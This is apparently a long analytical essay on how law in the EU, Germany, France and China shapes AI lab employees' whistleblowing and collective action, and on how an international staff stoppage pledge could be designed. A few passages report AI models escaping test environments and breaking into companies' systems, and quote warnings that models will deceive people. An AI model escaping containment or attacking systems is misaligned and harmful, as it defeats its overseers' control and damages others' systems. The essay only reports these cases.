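Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems and models. Before then, the EU protected an employee who reported a lab only if the breach also affected another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019, which member states have written into national law, lets an employee report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. Employees may normally go public only after giving the authorities three months to act, unless there is an obvious or imminent danger to the public. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason, so the employee would not have to prove retaliation.

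The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them further questions through an encrypted inbox.

The directive covers breaches of law but, unlike the British rules, does not cover dangers as such. However, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. An engineer who reported that managers had hidden a model's escape from a test environment would therefore be reporting a breach as well as a danger, while someone who only thought that the industry was moving too fast would have no breach to report. The directive also does not protect people who stop work.

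Geography limits these rules more than their wording does, because most people who train leading models work in the United States or Britain. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European employment law against a dismissal in California. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, fills a little of this gap. It lists not retaliating against staff who warn the authorities about systemic risk as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

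### Works councils and the right to refuse in Germany and France

Employees in much of Europe also elect works councils, which represent them inside a company and are separate from unions. These councils have considerable power over how an employer uses AI on its staff but very little over what AI it builds.

In Germany an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A lab's council could therefore block software that tracked researchers' messages to each other, and this would help anyone organising a protest. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what they did in those accounts. Management must keep the council informed about the business, including its production plans, but the council can't veto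 those plans or call a strike.

German employees have more say at board level. They elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees in Germany and half at those with more than 2,000, where the shareholders' side can usually break a tie. The DeepMind researcher hoped for a similar seat on Alphabet's board, but no leading lab has its headquarters in Germany.

In France, an employer must wait for the opinion of its social and economic committee, the equivalent of a works council, but is free to ignore it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of new AI tools because the pilot had started before the committee finished its consultation. Committee members can also raise a formal alert if the company's products seriously threaten public health or the environment, and can take the matter to the state's local representative if the employer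 does nothing for a month. A court would have to decide whether this right covers AI models, but a model that helped people make biological weapons would be a plausible case.

DeepMind staff want a right to refuse work, and German law already provides a qualified version of it. In the 1980s a doctor at a pharmaceutical company refused to develop an anti-nausea drug because an army might use it to keep soldiers fighting after a nuclear attack. The Federal Labour Court held in 1989 that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, even if colleagues see nothing wrong with the task. The employer may still dismiss the employee if it has no other suitable work. A large lab could usually find other work for one objector, but not for half of its researchers, so the right is strongest for people who act alone.

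German unions may call strikes only in pursuit of a collective agreement, so a strike over military customers is about as legally doubtful there as in Britain. In France, any two employees of a private company can strike without a union, a ballot or advance notice, as long as they have a demand about their work. They must stop work completely, so French law wouldn't protect a research strike.

Nobody has reported a strike, union drive or public staff petition at Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known AI lab, although its military work could have prompted one. In 2025 Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software, and an agreement with the French armed forces ministry followed. French law makes it easy to start a strike, so legal obstacles are unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of collective action. Mistral's staff may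 approve of the military work, since many Europeans see a local supplier as a way for their armies to depend less on the United States.

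## What Chinese lab employees can and cannot do

Staff at Chinese AI labs have been as quiet in public as staff at Mistral, but their silence is harder to interpret because people in China can go to prison for organising. The best-known labs are DeepSeek in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI in Beijing and the AI teams of large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. No joint statement on safety by their employees is publicly known. Yet Chinese workers often protest about pay, and senior Chinese scientists warn openly that AI could escape human control.

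### Unions, strikes and public order

Chinese employees may form a union only within the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, so lab staff couldn't choose a sympathetic outside union as the DeepMind organisers did. A new workplace branch needs approval from the federation's next level up. When employees stop work, the Trade Union Law requires the union to pass on their demands and to help the employer resume work as soon as possible.

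China's 1975 and 1978 constitutions included a freedom to strike, but the 1982 constitution dropped it. Striking is not a crime in itself, and it is common. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that closed in 2025, recorded nearly 1,800 strikes and worker protests in 2023, many of them over unpaid wages. But no Chinese statute protects strikers as the National Labor Relations Act protects those in the United States, and a company can dismiss them for breaking its rules. Workers may refuse an order that breaks safety rules and puts them in danger. Like section 502 in the United States, this right helps a miner much more than a researcher who fears what a model might do elsewhere.

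Organisers run a greater risk than other strikers. Police often charge them with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone who repeatedly gathers others to do it. In minor cases, police can detain people for up to 15 days without trial. Another offence, gathering a crowd to disturb social order, carries three to seven years for ringleaders. It applies when a crowd causes serious losses by making work impossible, and the criminal code specifically lists scientific research as a kind of work it covers. A research strike is close to what this offence describes, except that prosecutors would have to argue that researchers who stayed at their desks were a crowd.

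### Secrecy law

China's law on state secrets covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Officials can classify a private lab's work if it matters to national security, though its training methods are not automatically state secrets. Staff who handle classified material need permission to go abroad, and for a period after they leave the job they can't freely travel or choose a new employer. A 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could do harm if it leaked.

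The counter-espionage law is vaguer. Since July 2023 it has covered giving foreign organisations any documents or data "related to national security and interests", even if they are unclassified. An employee can't know in advance whether a safety test result qualifies. American trade-secret law also discourages staff from sharing test results with outsiders, but an American who does so is more likely to face a lawsuit than a spying charge.

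### A petition inside a Chinese lab

Suppose a researcher at a Chinese lab writes a letter asking the company to test its next model for three more months before publishing its weights, and posts it in a chat group of 200 colleagues. No law forbids this letter. But the chat service can identify everyone in the group, because Chinese users have to register with their real identities. Its censors may also delete the letter if they think it could lead to joint action. Studies by King, Pan and Roberts found that this was the censors' main concern. The company could dismiss the researcher for breaking its confidentiality rules. The researcher could take the dismissal to labour arbitration and might win compensation, but the dismissal might still deter colleagues from writing similar letters.

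The legal danger depends a lot on what the researcher does next. Describing how the model helped a tester attack a computer network might disclose a secret. Inviting OpenAI staff to sign would involve foreigners, and a public gathering would need police permission. Writing to a ministry would be safer, because China has an official system for citizens' complaints. Several people may sign such a letter, but they can send no more than five representatives to deliver a joint complaint in person. In 2019 the central government also promised rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers, though that was policy guidance rather than a statute an employee could rely on in court.

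So the safest petition is a private one to the government, without technical details or foreign signatories. It might persuade an official, but it would not help colleagues who are waiting to see how many others agree, because they would never learn how many people signed.

Signing somebody else's letter would not be much easier. The organisers of Pacing the Frontier verified signatories by company email address or proof of employment, suggesting a photo of a staff badge, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). About 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names from the public. An employee in Hangzhou who used the company's email would probably leave a record on its servers. Sending a badge photo from a private account would still mean trusting a foreign organisation to keep it safe for years.

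### Passports and exit bans

In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched leading American ones and apparently cost much less to train. That March, the press reported that DeepSeek staff had begun handing over their passports. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning prominent AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that the entrepreneurs might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire their technology, or that the US government might detain them as bargaining chips.

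In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that more private companies had begun asking their top researchers for their passports, because the researchers' work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, in The Next Web, summarises the report. Some employees heard that this was company policy and others that it was government guidance. The difference matters legally, because China's passport law forbids anyone to hold another person's passport unlawfully. A private company has no obvious power to take the passport of someone who doesn't handle classified work, but few people would sue an employer they hope to keep working for.

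By September, the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies also needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarized in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The summary dates the government's restrictions at Alibaba and DeepSeek to the beginning of 2026, nearly a year after the first reports of restrictions at DeepSeek. The state may have taken over what began as a company rule, but nobody has confirmed this.

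The law itself changed on 15 September 2026. 新华网's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), the official text from the state news agency Xinhua, sets out several grounds for an exit ban, which is an order that stops a person leaving the country. Two could affect lab staff:

- The commerce ministry and other central departments can ban a citizen who has broken rules on exporting goods or technology in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The text gives no maximum length for this ban.
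- Central departments or provincial governments can ban a citizen who has broken the law abroad and endangered national security and interests. This ban lasts from six months to three years after the person returns.

Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but they need not tell the person anything if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, argues that someone who never learns of the decision cannot realistically get a court to review it, according to 阿波罗新闻网's *快逃！中共出境新规藏骇人之处* (2026), which reprints a Taiwanese newspaper report. He also thinks giving the power to provinces makes abuse and inconsistent use more likely.

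A 2012 law already let central departments stop citizens from leaving China if they might endanger national security or interests. Gao calls the new rules a large expansion of that power, but they mainly make it clearer that technology is one of the reasons for a ban. They don't make signing a letter grounds for one, though sending technical evidence to organisers abroad might well qualify, since it could count as exporting technology without permission. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only "after there are cases of implementation", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

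The best-known reports of exit bans on AI founders concern Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that Meta bought for $2 billion before Beijing forced the companies to undo the deal. The September rules make it more plausible that China has restricted leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs, including the founders of Manus. Gao says the rules confirm these reports, but they allow such bans only from September and don't show whom officials had already stopped.

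| Control | Basis | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exit ban for breaking export or technology rules | Law, since September 2026 | Published text, but no known case involving lab staff |
| Exit ban on people who may endanger national security | Law, since at least 2012 | Published text |
| Employers holding passports | Company rule, perhaps on government instructions | Press reports since March 2025, largely from unnamed sources |
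| Warnings not to visit the United States | Informal official advice | A press report from 2025 |
| Permission for relatives' trips | Instructions to particular people | Unnamed sources, September 2026 |
| Exit bans on Manus's founders | Unclear | Press reports, but no published decision |

None of these reports describes a penalty for protest. Officials seem to worry about leaks and losing talented people, and they would probably have introduced the same controls even if no lab employee anywhere had ever signed a letter. But the controls make collective action harder. A manager who holds an employee's passport has one more way to punish them, and employees' threat to resign together is weaker when they can't take jobs abroad. Employees also have little chance to meet foreign colleagues in person, as the Soviet and American physicists did before they trusted each other.

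### What happened to Chinese workers and scientists who organised

In the summer of 2018, workers at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to set up a branch of the official union. They complained of fines and unpaid housing contributions. Local union officials seemed willing to help at first, but then the company fired the leading workers, and the district union called their efforts illegal. When the workers tried to return to the factory in July, police detained about 30 people, including supporters.

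Students from some of China's best universities then came to help, many of them committed Marxists who believed they were defending the Party's own ideals. In August police raided a flat in the nearby city of Huizhou and detained about 50 of them. Over the next year the authorities arrested more people, including labour activists who had little to do with the factory. The workers had asked for something the law allows and had gone through the official union. The campaign seems to have alarmed the authorities most once people from other cities and universities joined, because it had become a network the Party did not control.

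Three months after the Huizhou raid, 122 Chinese scientists signed a joint letter and nothing happened to them. They published it online on 26 November 2018, the day news broke that the biologist He Jiankui had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. They called the experiment crazy and urged regulators to act quickly and investigate.

The letter matched state policy, since ministry guidelines from 2003 already banned implanting embryos used for research. But it was unclear which side officials would take when the scientists signed. The website of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had praised the experiment as a historic breakthrough before deleting the article. Three days after the letter, a vice-minister of science called the work illegal and unacceptable, and a court later sentenced He to three years in prison. So the signatories probably took a small risk, and they may have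 helped officials decide. The letter is the closest Chinese precedent for a safety letter by lab staff. But the scientists condemned one man who had broken the rules, whereas AI researchers would be criticising their own employers for work that the government wants done.

Chinese technology workers organised their largest protest a few months later, over working hours. In March 2019 an anonymous programmer created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. "996" means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and "ICU" refers to the intensive care unit, where the programmer thought this schedule would put people. Users listed companies that demanded these hours and added evidence. Within a few weeks more than 200,000 accounts had starred the page, which bookmarks it and adds to a public count.

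Web browsers made by Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon blocked the 996.ICU page. The companies couldn't delete it, because it was on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. The government could have blocked GitHub, as it had briefly done in 2013, but programmers had complained then that they needed the site for their work, and by 2019 the Chinese software industry depended on it even more. Employees of Microsoft and GitHub also published a letter supporting 996.ICU and asking their company to keep the page available to everyone.

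The protest had other advantages. Starring a page takes a second, and users didn't have to give their real names. The demand was modest, because Chinese labour law already limited overtime to 36 hours a month, and a 996 schedule exceeds that in less than two weeks. The organisers didn't call a strike or hold a gathering. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, defended the long hours as a blessing, and many companies kept them. In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court declared the 996 schedule illegal, but by then the government was in a wider conflict with the big technology companies, so the protest may have had little to do with the declaration.

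Lab employees could copy this method more easily than any other. They could use an anonymous page hosted abroad to ask Chinese labs to follow the safety rules they have announced. This would resemble 996.ICU in most respects, but it would be riskier for the participants because China has millions of programmers and perhaps only a few thousand people who work on its best models. A detail about one training run could be enough to identify whoever posted it.

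### Who may talk about AI risk

Employees of Chinese AI labs can discuss worries about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". An engineer who says that a model might escape its makers is therefore raising a concern that the president has also expressed. The engineer would get into much more trouble for adding that Chinese labs should stop building such models until someone solves the problem, because the government is counting on AI for economic growth.

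Several senior scientists have gone further than Xi. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has said that once large models are intelligent enough "they will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He also signed a foreign open letter in 2023 that asked labs worldwide to pause training of their most powerful models for six months, and he kept his position. MIRI, which wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, collected these statements to show that China would cooperate, so it had a reason to choose the most encouraging ones. They come from officials and academics, and none is from an employee of a company that trains leading models.

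These scientists have a channel to the government that an ordinary engineer lacks. In February 2025 Yao, Zeng and others helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state research institutes that represents China at international meetings and advises the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that the launch was a victory for a small group that had been warning about catastrophic risk for years, and that academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach China's leadership. Evgeny Velikhov had a similar position in the Soviet Union, but nobody has shown that the Chinese group has comparable influence. By mid-2025 the association had not produced any substantial domestic safety policy, and Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed it mainly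 to gain a place in international talks.

Company staff speak in public less often. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. It was the company's first major public appearance since R1 made it famous. He said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, because AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. He said technology companies should then act as society's defenders. The forecast was bleak for an official event, but he was a single approved speaker and did not call for any action that would delay DeepSeek's next model.

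Chinese companies have also made commitments. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other companies signed a set of safety promises that a state-backed industry alliance had organised. Two years later DeepSeek went into more detail. Its risk policy of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). For each risk, the company compares a new model with those that others have already released:

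| Tier | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest model with public weights | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the best models available only through a company's own service | Extra analysis and safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | As strong as the best models of any kind, or stronger | Evidence of a comfortable safety margin, written records and the committee's approval |

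Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service. This is sensible, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters. But the tiers are relative, so if a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one may fall into a lower tier without being any safer. The tiers also govern publication rather than training, so they wouldn't slow the research that the Pacing the Frontier signatories worry about.

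DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members from departments including management, security, legal and the model team. Chinese rules on research ethics from 2023 set the same minimum, so DeepSeek may have created the committee partly to comply with them. A worried researcher might be able to raise an objection with a member from the model team, but neither Yicai Global nor its Chinese sister publication mentions a procedure for employees to object or any protection for those who do. The Chinese report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), also questions whether voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

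Other Chinese labs have also begun to restrict what they release. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax tested its new M4 model and found that it could escape from a test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company strengthened its defences and removed some capabilities from the public version. It will offer those capabilities only to selected Chinese research institutions. More than a thousand people signed a letter a week after a somewhat similar discovery at OpenAI. No staff letter from MiniMax is known, though the OpenAI incident was more serious because its models had broken into other companies' systems.

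### How Chinese media reported the American calls to slow down

Chinese lab staff could easily read about the letter Pacing the Frontier. The day after it appeared, an article on Huxiu (虎嗅网) included a full translation and the number of signatories from each company. The writer thought it remarkable that the people who build AI had collectively admitted they couldn't stop by themselves. The article also relayed a sceptical comment from an American forum asking whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, had just reached the top of the rankings.

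State media took up that suspicion in September, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Party-owned Global Times, concluded that the executives wanted to keep their dominance of the market. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had signed enormous contracts for computing power. A Chinese analyst told the newspaper that stricter testing requirements would slow newcomers more than established companies. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

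Some of this criticism is reasonable, and Karpf and others made similar points in the United States. The newspaper also had plenty to criticize in Amodei's essay, where he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and supported continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese researcher who agreed with him about the pace of AI could seem to agree that China should stay behind. The July letter was easier to support because it contained nothing against China. But its signatories asked the US government to lead the effort, so a Chinese employee who signed it would have been petitioning a rival state.

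The Chinese government has shown no wish to slow AI development either. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that Beijing has instead promoted models with public weights and founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai with 28 other countries. Chinese models do have to pass a government safety and content review before release. Employees might take this to mean that the state is already handling safety, although the review doesn't cover changes that companies make afterwards.

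### Fear, indifference or trust

Chinese lab staff may be silent because they are afraid of punishment, aren't very worried, or trust the government to act in time. Fear is enough to explain why nobody has published a signed letter. The law is vague, the Jasic arrests are well known, and researchers whose employers hold their passports are already aware of their employers' power over them.

Fear is a weaker explanation for the absence of anonymous protest. Programmers also had reason to be afraid in 2019, yet 996.ICU, their online protest against long working hours, spread within days. A similar page about AI safety would be easy to create, but none has attracted much notice. The comparison isn't conclusive, because internet controls have tightened since then and lab researchers are easier to identify. But it suggests that many of these researchers care less about AI risk than the programmers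 cared about their hours, or at least don't think a protest would help.

Public opinion in China is consistent with this. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But lab researchers may not share the public's view, and people in China may not tell a pollster what they think. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the method hid their individual answers.

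That method, the list experiment, could also help explain the silence of lab staff. Researchers would randomly divide employees into two groups. One group would see four harmless statements, and each person would report only how many they agreed with. The other group would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "my company should delay its next model for safety reasons". If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, researchers would estimate that about 40% of employees want a delay, without learning any individual's opinion.

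If only 10% said so when asked directly, roughly three in ten would be hiding their views out of fear. If both figures were low, staff would not be very worried. Another list could test whether they expect the government to step in before a model becomes dangerous. Even with 500 people in each group, the estimate could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points. Foreign researchers would also need official permission to run such a survey in China, and they would be unlikely to get it.

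Chinese researchers who work abroad are easier to study. Meta's chief scientist, Zhao Shengjia, who grew up in China, signed the July letter, but he is one person and chose to make his career in America, so his signature is weak evidence of what researchers in Hangzhou think. ByteDance has AI researchers in Singapore and the United States, where signing a letter is much safer. If they spoke up about safety while their colleagues in Beijing stayed silent, fear would be the likelier explanation for the silence in Beijing. Silence from both groups would be some evidence of indifference or trust, although many of the researchers abroad have families in China and may want to go home.

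## International employee pledges and how they could be designed

Staff at Chinese labs run much greater risks by organising than staff in San Francisco or London, so designers of an international pledge have to decide whether it needs Chinese staff to sign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a conditional pledge, includes them. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would promise that if at least N people at each lab sign, they will all stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months. The author leaves both numbers open and hopes someone else will run the project.

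### How the conditional pledge would work

The author would begin with a survey of lab employees, asking whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Earlier surveys asked researchers how worried they were, which is weak evidence of what they would give up. A university or similar institution would probably have to run this one, because an ethics board would want to review it and participants could lose their jobs if their answers leaked.

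If enough people accepted some version of the pledge, a website would collect signatures under real names. It would keep the names secret until the condition was met, but publish a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The count would show the public how many researchers were ready to make a serious sacrifice, and could help signatories anticipate a stoppage and arrange their finances and time off. Anyone could withdraw, and anyone who left their lab would be required to.

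Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. In the United States, the last option has the same legal weakness as any other research strike.

The pledge deals well with thresholds, because nobody has to stop work until enough others have promised to, but less well with free riding. If 100 people sign at a lab where N is 50, any one of them could keep working without making much difference. The website would publish the names once the pledge took effect, so colleagues could see who had broken their word, but the proposal includes no other penalty.

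The author expects some researchers to refuse the pledge because they think their own work is harmless or that AI's benefits outweigh the danger. Others could not afford months without pay or would risk their visas. Researchers at Chinese labs might also attract their government's attention. The author asks readers whether a version of the pledge without them would be worthwhile.

Even a pledge that never took effect could help, in the author's view. A high number of signatures would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, and a low number would undermine the claim that the industry can regulate itself. But managers would also learn from a low number that their staff were very unlikely to stop work, which could weaken the next petition.

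The pledge also includes no demands for the companies to meet. An employer can end a strike by agreeing to the union's terms, but a lab could prevent this stoppage only by persuading people not to sign. The pledge is therefore a way to gain time and attract attention, but a poor bargaining tool.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the seven labs has 500 eligible staff and N is 50. At each of the five American-owned labs, 20% (100 people) are willing to sign. At Alibaba and DeepSeek, 2% are willing (10 people at each). Altogether, 520 people are willing to stop work, but none of them does, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are each 40 signatures short and extra signatures at the other labs can't make up the difference.

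| Rule | Does it take effect? | Who stops work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 signatures at each of the seven labs | No | Nobody |
| 50 signatures at any five of the seven | Yes | 500 people at the American-owned labs, and the 20 in China if the wording binds them |
| 50 at each American-owned lab and 10 at each Chinese one | Yes, with no signature to spare in China | 520 people |

A pledge that requires enough signatures from every lab is fragile even where no government interferes. If each of seven labs independently had a 90% chance of reaching 50 signatures, there would be about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that all seven did and about a 97% chance that at least five did.

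"Any five of seven" therefore looks much better, but changing the rule may change who is willing to sign. Suppose 60 of the 100 willing people at each American-owned lab would stop only if the Chinese labs did too. Only 40 at each lab would sign the looser pledge, so it would fail as well. The survey would need a separate question for each version.

Separate thresholds for each country have a different weakness. If ten of a Chinese lab's 500 people stopped work, the lab would hardly slow down, so Western staff would gain little beyond a gesture of solidarity. A threshold of ten would also be easy to manipulate. Beijing could tell ten reliable employees at each Chinese lab to sign, and so start a stoppage at all five American-owned labs. It could do the same with a threshold of 50, but more people would have to keep the secret.

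The main obstacle may be too few signatures at some American labs. If the counts that thezvi quoted for the July letter date from its launch, only about 40 signatures came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. An N of 50 would then have failed at four of the seven labs, including Meta and xAI, even though the letter didn't ask anyone to stop work. Even "any five of seven" would have been too strict.

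The number of signatories may also be the wrong test, since fifty people from scattered teams would matter far less than the few dozen who run a crucial training process. The organisers could require signatures from particular teams, but they would then have to record each signatory's team, and guessing who signed is much easier in a team of 30 than in a lab of 500.

### How long a stoppage could last

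Signatories would want to know whether K months is long enough for someone else to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

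If the closed labs stopped making progress while open-weight developers continued at the same pace, a K of two months would leave the closed labs about a month ahead. Three months would use up their lead, and six would put them about three months behind. That is a serious objection to a long stoppage at American labs alone. But the pledge wouldn't stop a lab's progress completely, because only some of its staff would leave.

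The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions and puts the gap at 8 to 10 months when the questions are private and 4 to 6 months when they are public. Developers may find it easier to tune a model to questions they can see. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026.

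None of these figures covers the unreleased models that labs use for their own research, so a lab could be three months ahead in public and much further ahead in private. The gap also doesn't measure how fast the followers would move on their own, since they can now learn from what the leaders publish and sell. It isn't a gap between America and China either, because Amazon makes open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

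The choice of labs matters as much as K. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon is on the pledge's list, so both could continue even if all seven labs reached N. A commenter on the proposal estimated in the spring that the companies they trusted least, such as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. A stoppage of a few weeks would avoid most of this problem and might attract nearly as much attention, but it would do less for safety research.

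### Red lines written in advance

A conditional pledge takes effect once enough people sign, whatever the companies do. Under another proposal, from an online forum, employees would sign an agreement to resign if their lab crossed a stated red line. They would all sign the same text, because an employer can more easily ignore hundreds of slightly different promises. A third party would keep the names, tell the employer how many people had signed, and perhaps rule on whether the company had crossed the line.

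The hard part of designing a pledge is choosing the line that would trigger resignations. If it is too minor, managers won't believe that employees would give up millions of dollars in shares over it, and if it is too extreme, resigning may come too late to help. A company could also use loopholes. If the line were "no release without outside testing", the company could comply by giving testers only a weekend. A better version would state how many days testers get, which model they test and who publishes the results.

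Employees could base their pledges on commitments that companies have already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Managers would find it awkward to call employees unreasonable for holding the company to its own policy. But companies can rewrite their policies, as Google and Anthropic have done, so employees should copy the wording into their own agreement.

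On 8 December 2026 anti-nuclear campaigners addressed a letter to AI lab staff. According to The Nation's *Philip Webber* (2026), the magazine's page for one of the letter's two authors, the signatories included more than 40 disarmament leaders, the Nobel peace laureate Dmitry Muratov and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The magazine's summary says they urged staff to act "before their leverage disappears". According to Eastmoney's *AI失控警报狂响！诺奖得主、知名学者等联名敦促划定“红线”* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, the campaigners asked researchers and engineers to write down what would make the technology too dangerous to continue, and to consider sharing it with colleagues or the public. They also asked them to speak out or leave if their company crosses that line.

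| | Conditional pledge | Resignation agreement | December letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets it off | Enough signatures at each lab | The company crosses a shared line | The company crosses the employee's own line |
| What the employee does | Stops capability work for K months | Resigns | Speaks out or resigns |
| How the company can avoid it | Persuade staff not to sign | Stay within the line | Stay within the line, if it knows where the line is |
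| Who has the names | The organisers, until the pledge takes effect | A third party | Anyone the employee tells |

The Nation illustrated the letter with a photograph of Joseph Rotblat, the only physicist to leave the wartime atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one. He recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they didn't know his real reason and couldn't follow his example.

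Telling colleagues about a red line beforehand would prevent that. But someone who follows the December letter's advice alone still resigns alone, with as little leverage as Jacob Coxon had. Organisers could combine the designs, so that staff stop work if the company crosses a line and at least 50 of them have signed. Managers would then know before a decision that it might lead to a stoppage, and could avoid one by changing the decision.

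The campaigners' advice also gives individuals a job that others had given to governments. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The December letter appeared about three weeks before that deadline.

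### Checking identities without exposing them

A conditional pledge has almost no consequences for its signatories until it takes effect, unless the list of names leaks. Without identity checks, a prankster or a rival company could sign many times. The proposal offers no risk-free way to confirm that somebody works at a lab.

The methods used for the July letter have the same drawbacks for an international pledge. A code sent to a work email address leaves a trace on the employer's server, and a badge photo gives the organisers evidence that would immediately identify the person.

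They could give such evidence to a law firm or university that has promised to reveal only the totals, an arrangement known as escrow. Lab staff will sometimes trust an outsider with their names, as the anonymous signatories of February 2026 did. Britain's Central Arbitration Committee plays a similar role for unions.

Cryptography can reduce how much anyone has to trust the escrow holder. Callisto, an American service for people reporting sexual assault, keeps each report encrypted and acts on it only when more than one person has named the same perpetrator. A pledge website could encrypt its list and divide the key among five trustees in different countries, so that opening it would take at least three of them. A hacker or a court would then have to reach three trustees instead of one. Encrypting the list would not protect an employee whose manager had already seen the verification email.

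Even the published counts could reveal which lab is which. The author would hide the labs' names, but a manager at OpenAI could sign the pledge and see which count went up. The website could prevent this by updating the counts once a week or by publishing ranges such as "25 to 49".

An employer that obtained the list could weaken the pledge without dismissing anyone, by moving signatories off important projects or offering a few of them a great deal of money. A former DeepMind researcher who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal in 2026 thought multimillion-dollar retention bonuses could split a group of senior people who threatened to leave together. The researcher therefore concentrated on persuading one executive.

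A state could do much worse to the people on the list. The US government could revoke their visas, as it did with foreign students, and China could use its vague laws on public order and secrets against them. The pledge increases the danger for Chinese staff because its website would publish every name as soon as the pledge took effect. The organisers could instead keep the Chinese names secret permanently and have the trustees certify those signatures, but Western signatories would then have to rely on the trustees to tell them who had stopped work.

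### Whether safer acts could count

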